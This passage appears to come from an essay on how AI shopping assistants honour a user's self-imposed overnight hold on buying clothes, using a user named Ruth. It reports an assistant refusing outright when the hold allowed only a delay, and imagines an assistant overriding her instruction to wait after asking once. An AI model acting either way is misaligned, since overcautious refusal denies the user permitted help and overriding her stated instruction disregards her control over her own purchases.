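Because Ruth explicitly asked for the hold, it can bind her overnight, but it doesn't permit the outright refusal she received. It also doesn't cover her message to her brother, because it is only a delay on clothes.

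A hold is also harder to build into current assistants than a spending limit. An assistant that handled it like the order for sweets would ask Ruth once and then buy the coat that evening, although she had told it to wait regardless. Payment software could enforce the delay more reliably by releasing the money at noon and ignoring requests to release it sooner. The model would then not need to judge whether she had reflected, and Ruth couldn't persuade it to buy the coat at eleven at night.
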